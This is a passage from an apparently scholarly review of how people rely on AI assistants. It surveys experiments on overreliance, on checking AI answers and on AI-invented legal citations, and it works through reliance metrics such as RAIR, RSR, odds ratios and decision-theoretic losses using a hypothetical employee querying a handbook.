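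The researchers conclude that participants who suspended judgment less often cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but the participants had no way of seeing that, and someone whose usual chatbot is good at film trivia has some reason to believe a similar one. If overreliance is judged by outcomes, these participants overrelied on a large scale. Whether their reliance was unreasonable depends on what their past experience entitled them to expect, which the experiments did not measure.

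The results also cannot show how often reliance does harm in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty. In July 2026 they put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed on the hardest one, about the car that a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right about the others. All three correctly answered that Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* wears a crown of braids, while Step 3.5 Flash had given several wrong answers: finger waves, side buns and loose waves. A participant who deferred to one of the newer models would probably have scored better than one who declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether suspension falls as far when the AI is usually right.

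Film details are also public, unlike the employee's leave rule, so better models and better search can correct errors about them. People who accept an available answer about film trivia may well do the same with the handbook, but the error rates measured on film trivia do not apply there.

### "Cognitive surrender"

An experiment can compare the harms and benefits of deferring to an AI only if the AI is sometimes right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

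In the first of three experiments, people with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. On those averages, the chatbot would raise accuracy overall if it was right more than about 38% of the time. This threshold is rough, since people might behave differently with an assistant that failed more or less often. But because the benefit depends on how often the assistant is right, results from one that is always wrong are weak evidence about whether people should use an assistant.

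Consulting the chatbot also raised confidence, even when its answer was wrong. Time pressure changed overall performance but did not remove the pattern, and the same was true of payment combined with feedback after each puzzle. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, as were those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on enjoyment of effortful thinking.

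Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. The accuracy figures don't show how much scrutiny people applied, because someone who studies the chatbot's reasoning closely and misses the flaw ends up with the same wrong answer as someone who never looked. Blanchard and colleagues similarly complain that nearly every study in the field measures reliance, but few measure whether people doubted the answer or tried to check it.

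Marcoccia and colleagues also note that Shaw and Nave, unlike them, did not measure whether people declined to answer. The puzzles also contain everything needed to solve them, so a person who distrusts the chatbot can work out the solution. The employee cannot work out whether her company allows split leave just by thinking about it.

She might still learn from experience that the assistant is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for the right option every time with some participants and for the wrong option every time with others.

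When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the consistently right AI 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the consistently wrong AI 48% of the time and the consistently right one no more often, at 38%.

Feedback had a much larger effect here than in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, probably because people can easily learn that an assistant is always wrong, but feedback on past answers is little help in judging the next one when the assistant is wrong only now and then. An assistant that answers correctly from a handbook but guesses at what the handbook leaves out is wrong in this occasional way. Feedback may also come late, since the employee might not learn of the mistake until HR rejects her leave form.

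### Whether people check when they can

None of these experiments recorded whether participants looked things up elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did, using a browser extension that logged the pages people visited. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a button that opened a Google search and an answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which was right on three of the six. Participants could also use any other source, and they earned ten pence for each correct answer.

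For each of the six questions, 82 participants checked at least one website that was not an AI tool. Another 63 never visited such a website. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check.

People were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They did check more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that judgement led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. A friendlier version of the chatbot, which opened its replies with "Amazing question!", had no detectable effect on checking, but people agreed with its wrong answers more often than with those of the neutral version.

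The chatbot's replies linked to its sources, but those links accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary websites that participants visited. People who wanted to check an answer mostly ran their own search. That can be a good habit for a public fact, because an independent source is a stronger check than one the chatbot picked. However, people have to open the cited page to see whether the chatbot reported its source correctly.

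Visiting ordinary websites did not make people measurably more accurate, possibly because Yazan and colleagues deliberately wrote questions on which web sources conflict or mislead. For example, their answer key names Colombia as the South American country with the most plant diversity after Brazil, while a Wikipedia page ranks Venezuela higher. Checking websites would probably help more with questions that a reliable page answers.

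People who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher, and the researchers suggest consulting them as a strategy. The evidence for this is weak, because the same people did no better on questions for which they consulted more AI pages than usual. Their higher scores may be due to the kind of person who uses several tools.

One question, similar to the employee's problem, was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025. The correct option was "None", and the chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. Someone checking that answer can find reports of similar investments in other years or of other sizes, but is unlikely to find a page stating that no such fund exists. This was the question participants felt least familiar with and least confident about.

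### What prompts a check

We cannot tell from logs of visited pages why people check. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity for half an hour on tasks from their own work. The participants thought aloud as they worked and did not know beforehand that the study was about checking.

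Participants often doubted a reply when it clashed with something they already knew. One noticed that ChatGPT had merged two items from a list in a paper. Another doubted a summary because it didn't use the authors' language. Participants who asked for summaries of papers they knew checked some of the details, but they often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One researcher, looking into an unfamiliar field, said of a method in the reply, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". Several participants, however, insisted on checking whatever the topic.

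Six of the 16 participants put off checking claims until they needed them for a paper or thesis. This saves effort because people never use much of what they read in a chat. It works only if they remember which claims they haven't checked, and a one-hour session was too short to show whether they did.

Some checks failed. One participant asked the tool for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Others searched a paper for the tool's wording and missed the relevant passage because the tool had paraphrased it. One checked a quotation, found it accurate, and accepted the next two without checking them.

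*Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes similar triggers for checking, based on interviews with chatbot users in the United States and India. Interviewees tended to check when an answer contradicted their assumptions or when a mistake would have serious consequences, for instance in a question about their legal rights. Most took links as a sign of accuracy and felt no need to open them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Those who did check often compared the answers of two chatbots. This can expose an invented detail if the second chatbot invents a different one, but both may make the same plausible guess.

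The interviews and the think-aloud study suggest that checking depends on the situation, while Yazan and colleagues found that it depended mainly on the person. These findings are compatible because the situation hardly changed between Yazan's questions: all were trivia with the same small reward, and most participants knew little about any of the topics. Neither of the other two studies is large or representative enough to show how common each trigger for checking is, and CNTI avoids giving numbers for that reason.

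The employee has no existing view about split leave that the reply could contradict, so only the stakes are likely to prompt her to check it. She may well contact HR if she realises her income depends on the answer, but a citation to the handbook's page on parental leave could be enough to reassure her.

### Fabricated cases in court

People sometimes fail to check an AI's answers even when the stakes are high and checking is easy. Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly filed court documents that cite cases an AI invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184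 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill.

The total roughly tripled in under ten months, but it is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and contained no mistakes, or how many false citations went unnoticed. The count also rises because more lawyers now use AI and because judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases.

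Answers from specialised tools still need more checking than users might hope. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those tools have probably changed since the tests.

Some of the errors concern documents in the case itself, which the parties could open and read. For a lawyer's filing in a Maryland federal court in January 2026, Charlotin records one invented case, as well as one invented exhibit or submission and four misrepresented ones.

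Opposing lawyers and judges discover invented court cases because they can look them up and have good reason to do so. Few answers to workplace questions are checked this way. If the assistant invents a rule about leave, the employee may be the only person who reads its reply before she acts on it.

Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers over such filings, and Blanchard and colleagues note that judges treat them as a lawyer's failure to check their work, not as excusable faults in a tool. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, by contrast, sided with the customer, holding the airline responsible and rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

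Lawyers have a duty to check what they file and the training to do it, while Moffatt was a customer using the airline's own service. An employee who asks a general chatbot about her leave has a weaker excuse than one who asks an assistant her employer provides. The second employee could argue, as Moffatt did, that she was entitled to rely on the organisation's own answer. The Moffatt decision would not settle her claim, because it came from a tribunal in one Canadian province and concerned a customer.

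## Counting correct and incorrect reliance case by case

The film experiments could not show who gave up a correct answer because of the AI. To track whether people change their minds on a particular question, researchers usually ask them to answer it before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward.

### Answering before and after

This procedure comes from research on advice between people, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The user is the judge, who makes the decision, and the assistant is the advisor. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, made a prediction with two possible answers and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and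 rated their confidence again.

The first answer matters because people often agree with an AI before they see its advice. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a measure that records only whether the final answer matches the AI's cannot distinguish such agreement from reliance. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an AI is right on ten of twenty questions, and a person working alone also gets ten right. If the AI is also right on eight of the person's ten, she will match 80% of its right answers even if she ignores its advice.

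### The measures, worked through on 200 questions

In a hypothetical test, the employee answers 200 questions about her handbook, each once before and once after reading the assistant's answer. For now, the right answer is whatever the handbook supports, so "the handbook doesn't cover this" is right for questions it doesn't answer.

Her first answer differs from the assistant's on 100 questions, and one of the two is right each time. The assistant is right on 60 of these, and she switches to its answer on 45 of those 60. She is right on the other 40, but she keeps her answer on only 16 and changes it on 24. On the remaining 100 questions, she and the assistant agree from the start. Both are right on 80 of them and wrong on 20, and she keeps her answer on all 100.

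| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the assistant's ÷ all questions | 169 ÷ 200 = 0.85 |
| Switch rate | Switches to the assistant's answer ÷ questions with an initial disagreement | 69 ÷ 100 = 0.69 |
| Overreliance rate | Wrong assistant answers that the user ends up giving ÷ all wrong assistant answers | 44 ÷ 60 = 0.73 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a right assistant answer ÷ questions with a wrong first answer and right advice | 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 |
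| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept ÷ questions with a right first answer and wrong advice | 16 ÷ 40 = 0.40 |

Another common measure, weight of advice, is for numerical answers. It divides the distance the user moved by the distance between her first answer and the advice:

|final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

If the employee first guesses eight weeks of leave, the assistant answers sixteen and she settles on twelve, the weight is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Raees and Papangelis invert this fraction in the appendix to their review. Schemmer and colleagues object that the measure does not account for whether the advice was right. The measure also works poorly for questions like the one about split leave. A yes-or-no answer has no midpoint, so the weight can only be 0 or 1, and "the handbook does not cover this" cannot be placed on a numerical scale.

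Studies calculate the overreliance rate differently, so readers need to know which formula was used. The 0.73 in the table includes 20 questions on which the employee had made the same mistake by herself. Without those questions, the rate is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60, which is 1 minus RSR. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the same 24 mistakes by all 100 disagreements, which gives 0.24 for the same employee.

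### Why RAIR and RSR come as a pair

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR in 2022, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) developed them further. Both measures leave out questions on which the user's first answer and the AI's answer are both right or both wrong. If the user's first answer, the AI's answer and the user's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If both the user and the AI are wrong at first and the user's final answer is right, she has done something useful, but it is hard to call it reliance.

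RAIR and RSR have to be read together. A user who accepts everything has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who rejects everything has the reverse. If a new interface raises RAIR and lowers RSR, people may just be relying on the AI more. Someone who switches at random on 70% of disagreements would be expected to have a RAIR of 0.70 and an RSR of 0.30, and any random switcher's expected scores add up to 1. The employee's scores add up to 1.15, so she can tell good advice from bad, but not well. The 2022 paper uses a simpler threshold, doing better than a random guess on each measure. Her RSR of 0.40 is below one half, so it counts as overreliance.

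In the 2023 experiment, 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after advice from a classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced its verdict. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports that those participants had a higher RAIR, but their RSR did not differ significantly from that of the others. The highlighted words helped people accept good advice but did not significantly help them reject bad advice, a difference that a single accuracy score would not have revealed.

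Schemmer and colleagues also propose an overall test in their 2023 paper, which counts reliance as appropriate if the user and the AI together do better than either alone. The employee alone gets 120 of the 200 questions right, and the assistant alone gets 140. Together they get 141, one more than the assistant alone, so she passes the test even though she abandoned most of the right answers that the assistant contradicted.

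### What the pooled figure hides

The 40 questions on which the employee was right and the assistant wrong fall into two groups. For 30 of them, the right answer was "the handbook does not say", and she kept her answer on 8, an RSR of 0.27. For the other 10, the handbook contained the answer, and she kept hers on 8, an RSR of 0.80.

She is good at defending an answer she can point to on a page, but she usually gives way when she has correctly concluded that there is no answer to find. She switched to the assistant's unsupported answers on 73% of the gap questions, almost as often as she switched to its right answers (75%). On the gap questions she barely distinguishes good advice from bad, which the pooled RSR of 0.40 does not show.

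The pooled figure also depends on how many gap questions the researchers happened to include. With 10 gap questions and 30 others, the same behaviour would have produced an RSR of 0.67. Without any gap questions, the RSR would have been 0.80, and the researchers might have concluded that the employee handles wrong advice well.

Reporting the two groups separately makes each figure less precise, because it rests on fewer questions. If we treat the questions as independent observations, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 14% to 44% for the gap questions and from 49% to 94% for the others. A study comparing the two groups therefore needs many questions of each kind. The problem is worse for individual participants. In the hotel experiment, the classifier was wrong on eight reviews, and only those that a participant had first judged correctly counted towards that person's RSR. Some people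 may have no such cases, which is why Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reports a person's ratio only when there is at least one.

RSR also leaves out the gaps that the user missed before seeing the advice. Liu suggests also comparing the share of right answers before and after advice on all the questions that the AI gets wrong. Suppose that the 20 questions on which the employee and the assistant were both wrong were gap questions too, and that both had guessed the same plausible rule. The assistant would then have invented an answer to 50 gap questions. The employee recognised the gap in 30 of them before the advice (60%) and kept to that answer in 8 (16%).

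The "before" figure helps separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the questions. When Liu reanalysed a study of trip planning, people appeared to cope worse with bad advice on more complex trips, but the difference shrank substantially once the analysis accounted for their first answers. Liu also found that people who did well despite misleading advice about art tended to do worse when the advice was correct. Some of them may just have been stubborn, so results on wrong advice need to be read alongside results on correct advice.

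### The dominance view

In 2023, Federico Cabitza and colleagues proposed a third way of classifying the answers, based on whether the technology dominates the person's decision and whether that helps or harms. The table adapts a comparison by Casolin and colleagues and adds the number of questions from the example. The "traditional view" in the table uses only the advice and the final answer.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Questions | Traditional view | RAIR and RSR | Dominance view |
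|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 24 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
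| Right | Wrong | Right | 16 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 80 | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

"Beneficial over-reliance" here means only that the user replaced her own answer with the AI's and was right to do so.

The dominance view turns these counts into two odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. The first ratio, called automation bias, compares the odds of being misled with the odds of holding firm. The employee was misled on 24 of the 200 questions and held firm against wrong advice on 16:

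(24 ÷ 176) ÷ (16 ÷ 184) = 1.57

A value above 1 means that wrong advice misled her more often than she resisted it. The second ratio compares the odds of clinging to a wrong answer with the odds of accepting a correction:

(15 ÷ 185) ÷ (45 ÷ 155) = 0.28

A value below 1 means she accepted corrections more often than she refused them. Casolin and colleagues call this ratio detrimental algorithmic aversion, and Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) call it self-anchoring bias in *Under what influence*.

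Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios to RAIR and RSR partly because the calculation uses every question, which they expect to reduce statistical uncertainty. The gain seems doubtful, because the questions that the employee and the assistant both got right don't show how she handles wrong advice. Adding 200 more of them would change the first ratio only from 1.57 to 1.53. The odds ratios also hide her results on the gap questions as much as RSR does. With the total kept at 200, automation bias is 2.97 for the gap questions and 0.24 for the others.

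The same paper has good evidence against relying on the agreement rate. In one of its four medical studies, 12 radiologists read knee scans with a simulated AI, and in another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in X-rays. The radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's 71% of the time, and the orthopaedists' matched 72% of the time. But the self-anchoring ratio was 6.94 for the radiologists, who mostly kept their wrong diagnoses when the AI was right, and 0.20 for the orthopaedists, who mostly accepted the correction. The X-ray study was tiny, with 12 images per person, but the difference between the ratios is large and doesn't show up in the agreement rates.

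### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took the traditional view, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and two used the dominance view. Plain accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and eight each used the agreement and switch rates.

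Twenty of the 22 studies asked for answers in two or more steps. The share among all studies of reliance is probably lower, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and those studies have less need for a first answer.

Most of the studies involved people and tasks very unlike an employee looking something up in a handbook. Twenty studies recruited people without special expertise, usually crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Participants judged loan applications, identified birds, planned trips or solved logic puzzles, generally by choosing from a fixed set of answers, only one of which was correct. Raees and Papangelis say that reliance on generated text may need different measures and that researchers have barely explored this.

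RAIR and RSR can miss some cases of reliance when a question has more than two possible answers. With two options, either the employee or the assistant must be right whenever they disagree. But if the employee first answers "no, leave must be continuous" and the assistant answers "yes, in two blocks", both may be wrong about what the handbook supports. She might then switch from one unsupported answer to another, and neither RAIR nor RSR would count it. The 200-question example avoids this problem only because, by assumption, one of the two is right in every disagreement.

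### Offering "the material does not say"

To measure how people handle missing information, a study has to let them report that it's missing. Otherwise, an employee who has searched the handbook and found nothing must first guess an answer. If her guess matches the assistant's, she appears to have agreed with it from the start. If it differs, she has little reason to defend it. Either way, the study can't record that she noticed the information was missing and then accepted the assistant's answer.

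Kaate and colleagues offered "No answer" as a response, while Marcoccia and colleagues accepted a blank or "I don't know". A user can honestly say "I don't know" without opening the document, but "The document does not contain the answer" is a claim that someone can check. A study should offer both as separate responses, because otherwise a user who searched carefully will score the same as one who wasn't interested.

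The option has to appear on every question, including those the handbook answers, because otherwise users could tell which ones are gap questions. Offering it everywhere also reveals the opposite mistake, reporting a gap after missing the relevant page. Users may have made this mistake on some of the 60 questions the assistant got right, and in those cases switching to its answer would be good reliance on a grounded answer.

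Researchers could avoid the reminder that a visible option gives by letting participants type their answers and classifying them afterwards, though this takes more work and some replies would be ambiguous. They could also show the option to a random half of participants and measure the reminder's effect.

### Scoring against the material or the world

So far, we have judged correctness by the handbook. The employee may care more about what her company will actually allow, and some of the assistant's unsupported answers are correct by that standard.

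Suppose the handbook is accurate wherever it gives an answer, and the researchers ask the HR office about the 30 gap questions. They learn that the assistant's answer was true on 12 of them, and the employee had switched to it on 9 of those 12. The researchers must decide how to count her first answer, "the handbook does not say", which was true but doesn't answer whether the company allows split leave.

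| How to score the 30 gap questions | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Against the handbook | 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 | 16 ÷ 40 = 0.40 |
| Against company practice; "the handbook does not say" is always wrong | 54 ÷ 72 = 0.75 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Against company practice; "the handbook does not say" is right when the assistant is wrong | 54 ÷ 72 = 0.75 | 13 ÷ 28 = 0.46 |

The employee behaved identically in all three rows. Her RSR doubles in the second row because RSR ignores cases where her first answer and the assistant's both count as wrong. This excludes the 18 gap questions with a false assistant answer, which are the questions on which an invented answer could mislead her.

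The answer key should follow from the task. If a lawyer asks what a contract provides, an unsupported answer is a mistake even if it happens to describe what the parties do in practice. If the employee wants to plan her leave, the company's real policy matters, and rejecting a true answer makes planning harder. Participants need to know whether they are being asked what the document says or what is true. Someone told only to "answer correctly" may reasonably report a rule she believes the company follows, and a researcher scoring against the handbook would then mistake a misunderstanding for overreliance.

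Scoring reliance only by whether the supplied material supports the answer, or only by whether the answer is true, can mislead. An employee might remember that the notice period has changed and reject an answer that the material supports but that is out of date. That rejection counts as incorrect when scored for support and correct when scored for truth. Scoring every answer for both separates such cases and shows how many of the accepted unsupported answers were true. It also takes more work, because someone has to find out the company's practice on every question.

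Both keys still grade reliance by its outcome. Judging whether it was reasonable requires a comparison with a rational decision-maker.

### Asking for a first answer changes the second

People use an assistant differently once they have committed to an answer. The before-and-after design does not account for this effect, because it treats the first answer only as a measurement.

Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles with misleadingly obvious answers. One group worked alone and got 33% right. A second group could click on up to three prepared ChatGPT prompts from the start and got 49% right. A third group could answer alone before the prompts became available. Their first answers were 38% correct, similar to the group without help, and their final answers were 67% correct. They also used about twice as many prompts as the second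 group, 1.33 per person compared with 0.63.

The ChatGPT replies were always correct, so using them more could only help. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who answered first became more critical of the replies or merely more interested in them.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays. When an AI had flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had to make a diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first revised only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's.

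On the findings where the correct diagnosis was most certain, radiologists who answered first were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). With eight radiologists in one group and 11 in the other, these differences could easily be due to chance. They are consistent with the wider literature as summarised in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), which reports that answering first reduces overreliance on wrong advice but can lead people to reject good advice.

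The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell why giving a first answer increased use of the AI in one and reduced agreement with it in the other. The radiologists were experts with views of their own, while the puzzle solvers may have realised that they were stuck. Researchers can't assume that the effect of giving a first answer is small, or predict its direction.

For questions beyond the supplied material, giving a first answer may change more than the user's commitment. To answer "the handbook does not say", the employee has to look through the handbook. In ordinary use she would probably ask the assistant instead of searching, and would read its invented rule without knowing that the page on parental leave doesn't mention it. An RSR of 0.27 shows that a user often gives way after finding the gap, but it doesn't show what she would do if she had never looked.

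To estimate how much asking for a first answer changes people's reliance on the assistant, researchers could give the same questions to a separate group that sees the assistant's answers immediately. They could then compare how often each group's final answers are unsupported. They couldn't calculate RAIR or RSR for the separate group, because they wouldn't know what its members would have answered alone.

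## Comparing users with a rational decision-maker

Suppose the employee takes her questions to an experienced HR officer who is right 95% of the time. Following the officer's advice is sensible, but if she always follows it, she has a 64% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer over 20 questions. Her overreliance rate would be 100%, the same as if she always followed someone who is right half the time.

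How often people accept wrong AI answers depends partly on luck, so Fok and Weld prefer to grade people's strategy. Their paper, *In Search of Verifiability*, also shows that people can score well on reliance graded by outcomes while gaining little accuracy. In its example, Avery and Blake sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell when it is right. Both accept its right answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so their reliance is close to perfect. Yet using the AI raises Avery's accuracy only from 80% to 82%, and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

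To grade a strategy, researchers need to know how well the best available strategy would have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

### Baseline, benchmark and two kinds of loss

In this framework, a human recommender and an AI recommender each give an answer, and a decision-maker picks between them. The human recommender and the decision-maker can be the same person, who answers before and after seeing the AI's advice. The decision-maker's reliance level is the probability of picking the AI's answer when the two answers differ.

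Guo and colleagues compare the user with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same question and the same two answers. This decision-maker knows how often each party is right in each kind of case and picks the answer with the higher expected score.

In the handbook example, the employee and the assistant disagree on 100 questions, and each correct final answer earns one point. Suppose the assistant shows a matching handbook passage for 70 of these questions and is right on 56 of them. For the other 30, it shows no passage and is right on 4.

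| Quantity | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Best score from always following the same party | 60 ÷ 100 | 0.60 |
| Rational benchmark | Best score from choosing case by case | (56 + 26) ÷ 100 | 0.82 |
| Appropriate reliance level | How often the rational decision-maker follows the assistant | 70 ÷ 100 | 0.70 |
| Employee's reliance level | How often she follows it | 69 ÷ 100 | 0.69 |
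| Employee's score | Her right final answers | 61 ÷ 100 | 0.61 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Best score at the employee's own reliance level | (55.2 + 0.2 + 26) ÷ 100 | 0.814 |
| Reliance loss | Loss from relying too often or too rarely | (0.82 − 0.814) ÷ 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination loss | Loss from relying in the wrong cases | (0.814 − 0.61) ÷ 0.22 | 0.93 |

The rational decision-maker accepts every answer that comes with a passage, because 80% of these answers are right. When there is no passage, the rational decision-maker keeps the employee's own answer, because it is right in 26 out of 30 cases. Choosing case by case could add at most 0.22, the difference between the benchmark and the baseline. Both losses are fractions of this difference.

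For the mis-reliant benchmark, the rational decision-maker must accept exactly 69 answers, as the employee did, and so rejects one that has a passage. On average, 55.2 of the 69 accepted answers are right. The employee's own answer, used in place of the rejected one, has a 20% chance of being right, and she gets another 26 right on the questions without a passage.

The employee relies on the assistant about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. She gains one point over the baseline, out of a possible 22. She pays too little attention to whether there is a passage, and advice to trust the assistant less would not address that.

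The rational decision-maker also makes mistakes, accepting 14 wrong answers and rejecting 4 right ones. Counting wrong acceptances would treat those 14 as overreliance, although nobody could avoid them by looking only at whether the assistant shows a passage. Guo and colleagues define overreliance as a reliance level above the appropriate one. By that definition, the employee under-relies very slightly, even though she gave up 24 of the 40 answers she had right.

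Guo and colleagues measure both losses in points because a wrong reliance level doesn't always lower the score. If the person and the AI were both guessing, every level would score the same. The 100 questions on which the employee and the assistant agreed from the start don't affect the losses, since they add the same number of points to every score.

### What the user could have known

The benchmark depends on how much information we allow the rational decision-maker. So far, the decision-maker has known only whether the assistant shows a passage. The employee could also read the passages. If careful reading exposed all 14 wrong answers that came with a passage, the benchmark would rise to 0.96.

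This problem is worse in studies that use real documents, because no two questions are worded alike. If an analysis treats each question as a separate kind of case and learns the best choice from the same data, it will find the right choice every time. Guo and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound on the true benchmark. To estimate a lower bound, they group similar cases and test the groups on data they had set aside.

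The choice can change the diagnosis:

| What the rational decision-maker can tell apart | Benchmark | Appropriate reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with and without a passage | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Every question from every other | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the employee over-relies, although her discrimination loss is still larger than her loss from over-reliance. The first row is fairer to her because the upper bound assumes that some feature of each question shows whether she or the assistant is right, but she could not tell from the handbook or the reply whether an unwritten company rule is real.

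### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, using the upper bound and then confirming their conclusions with grouped cases. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with an AI about as accurate as the people were. They suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong ones. People with the AI also did better than people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

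In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. Telling people how accurate the AI was did help. Those people had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap explanation, and a similar reliance loss.

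In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

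### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory is another way to separate how well people distinguish good advice from how readily they accept advice in general. The hit rate is the share of correct advice a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect advice they accept. If both rates include only cases where the person initially disagreed with the advice, the hit rate equals RAIR and the false-alarm rate equals 1 minus RSR.

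Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and rises as the person gets better at telling the two apart. The criterion, c, measures bias. It is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it.

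| Who decides | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, all disagreements | 75% | 60% | 0.42 | −0.46 |
| Employee, wrong advice on gap questions only | 75% | 73% | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| Rational decision-maker using the passage cue | 93% | 35% | 1.89 | −0.56 |
| People in the datasets of Berger and colleagues | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The rational decision-maker leans towards acceptance slightly more than the employee does but is far more sensitive. On gap questions, the employee's sensitivity is almost zero.

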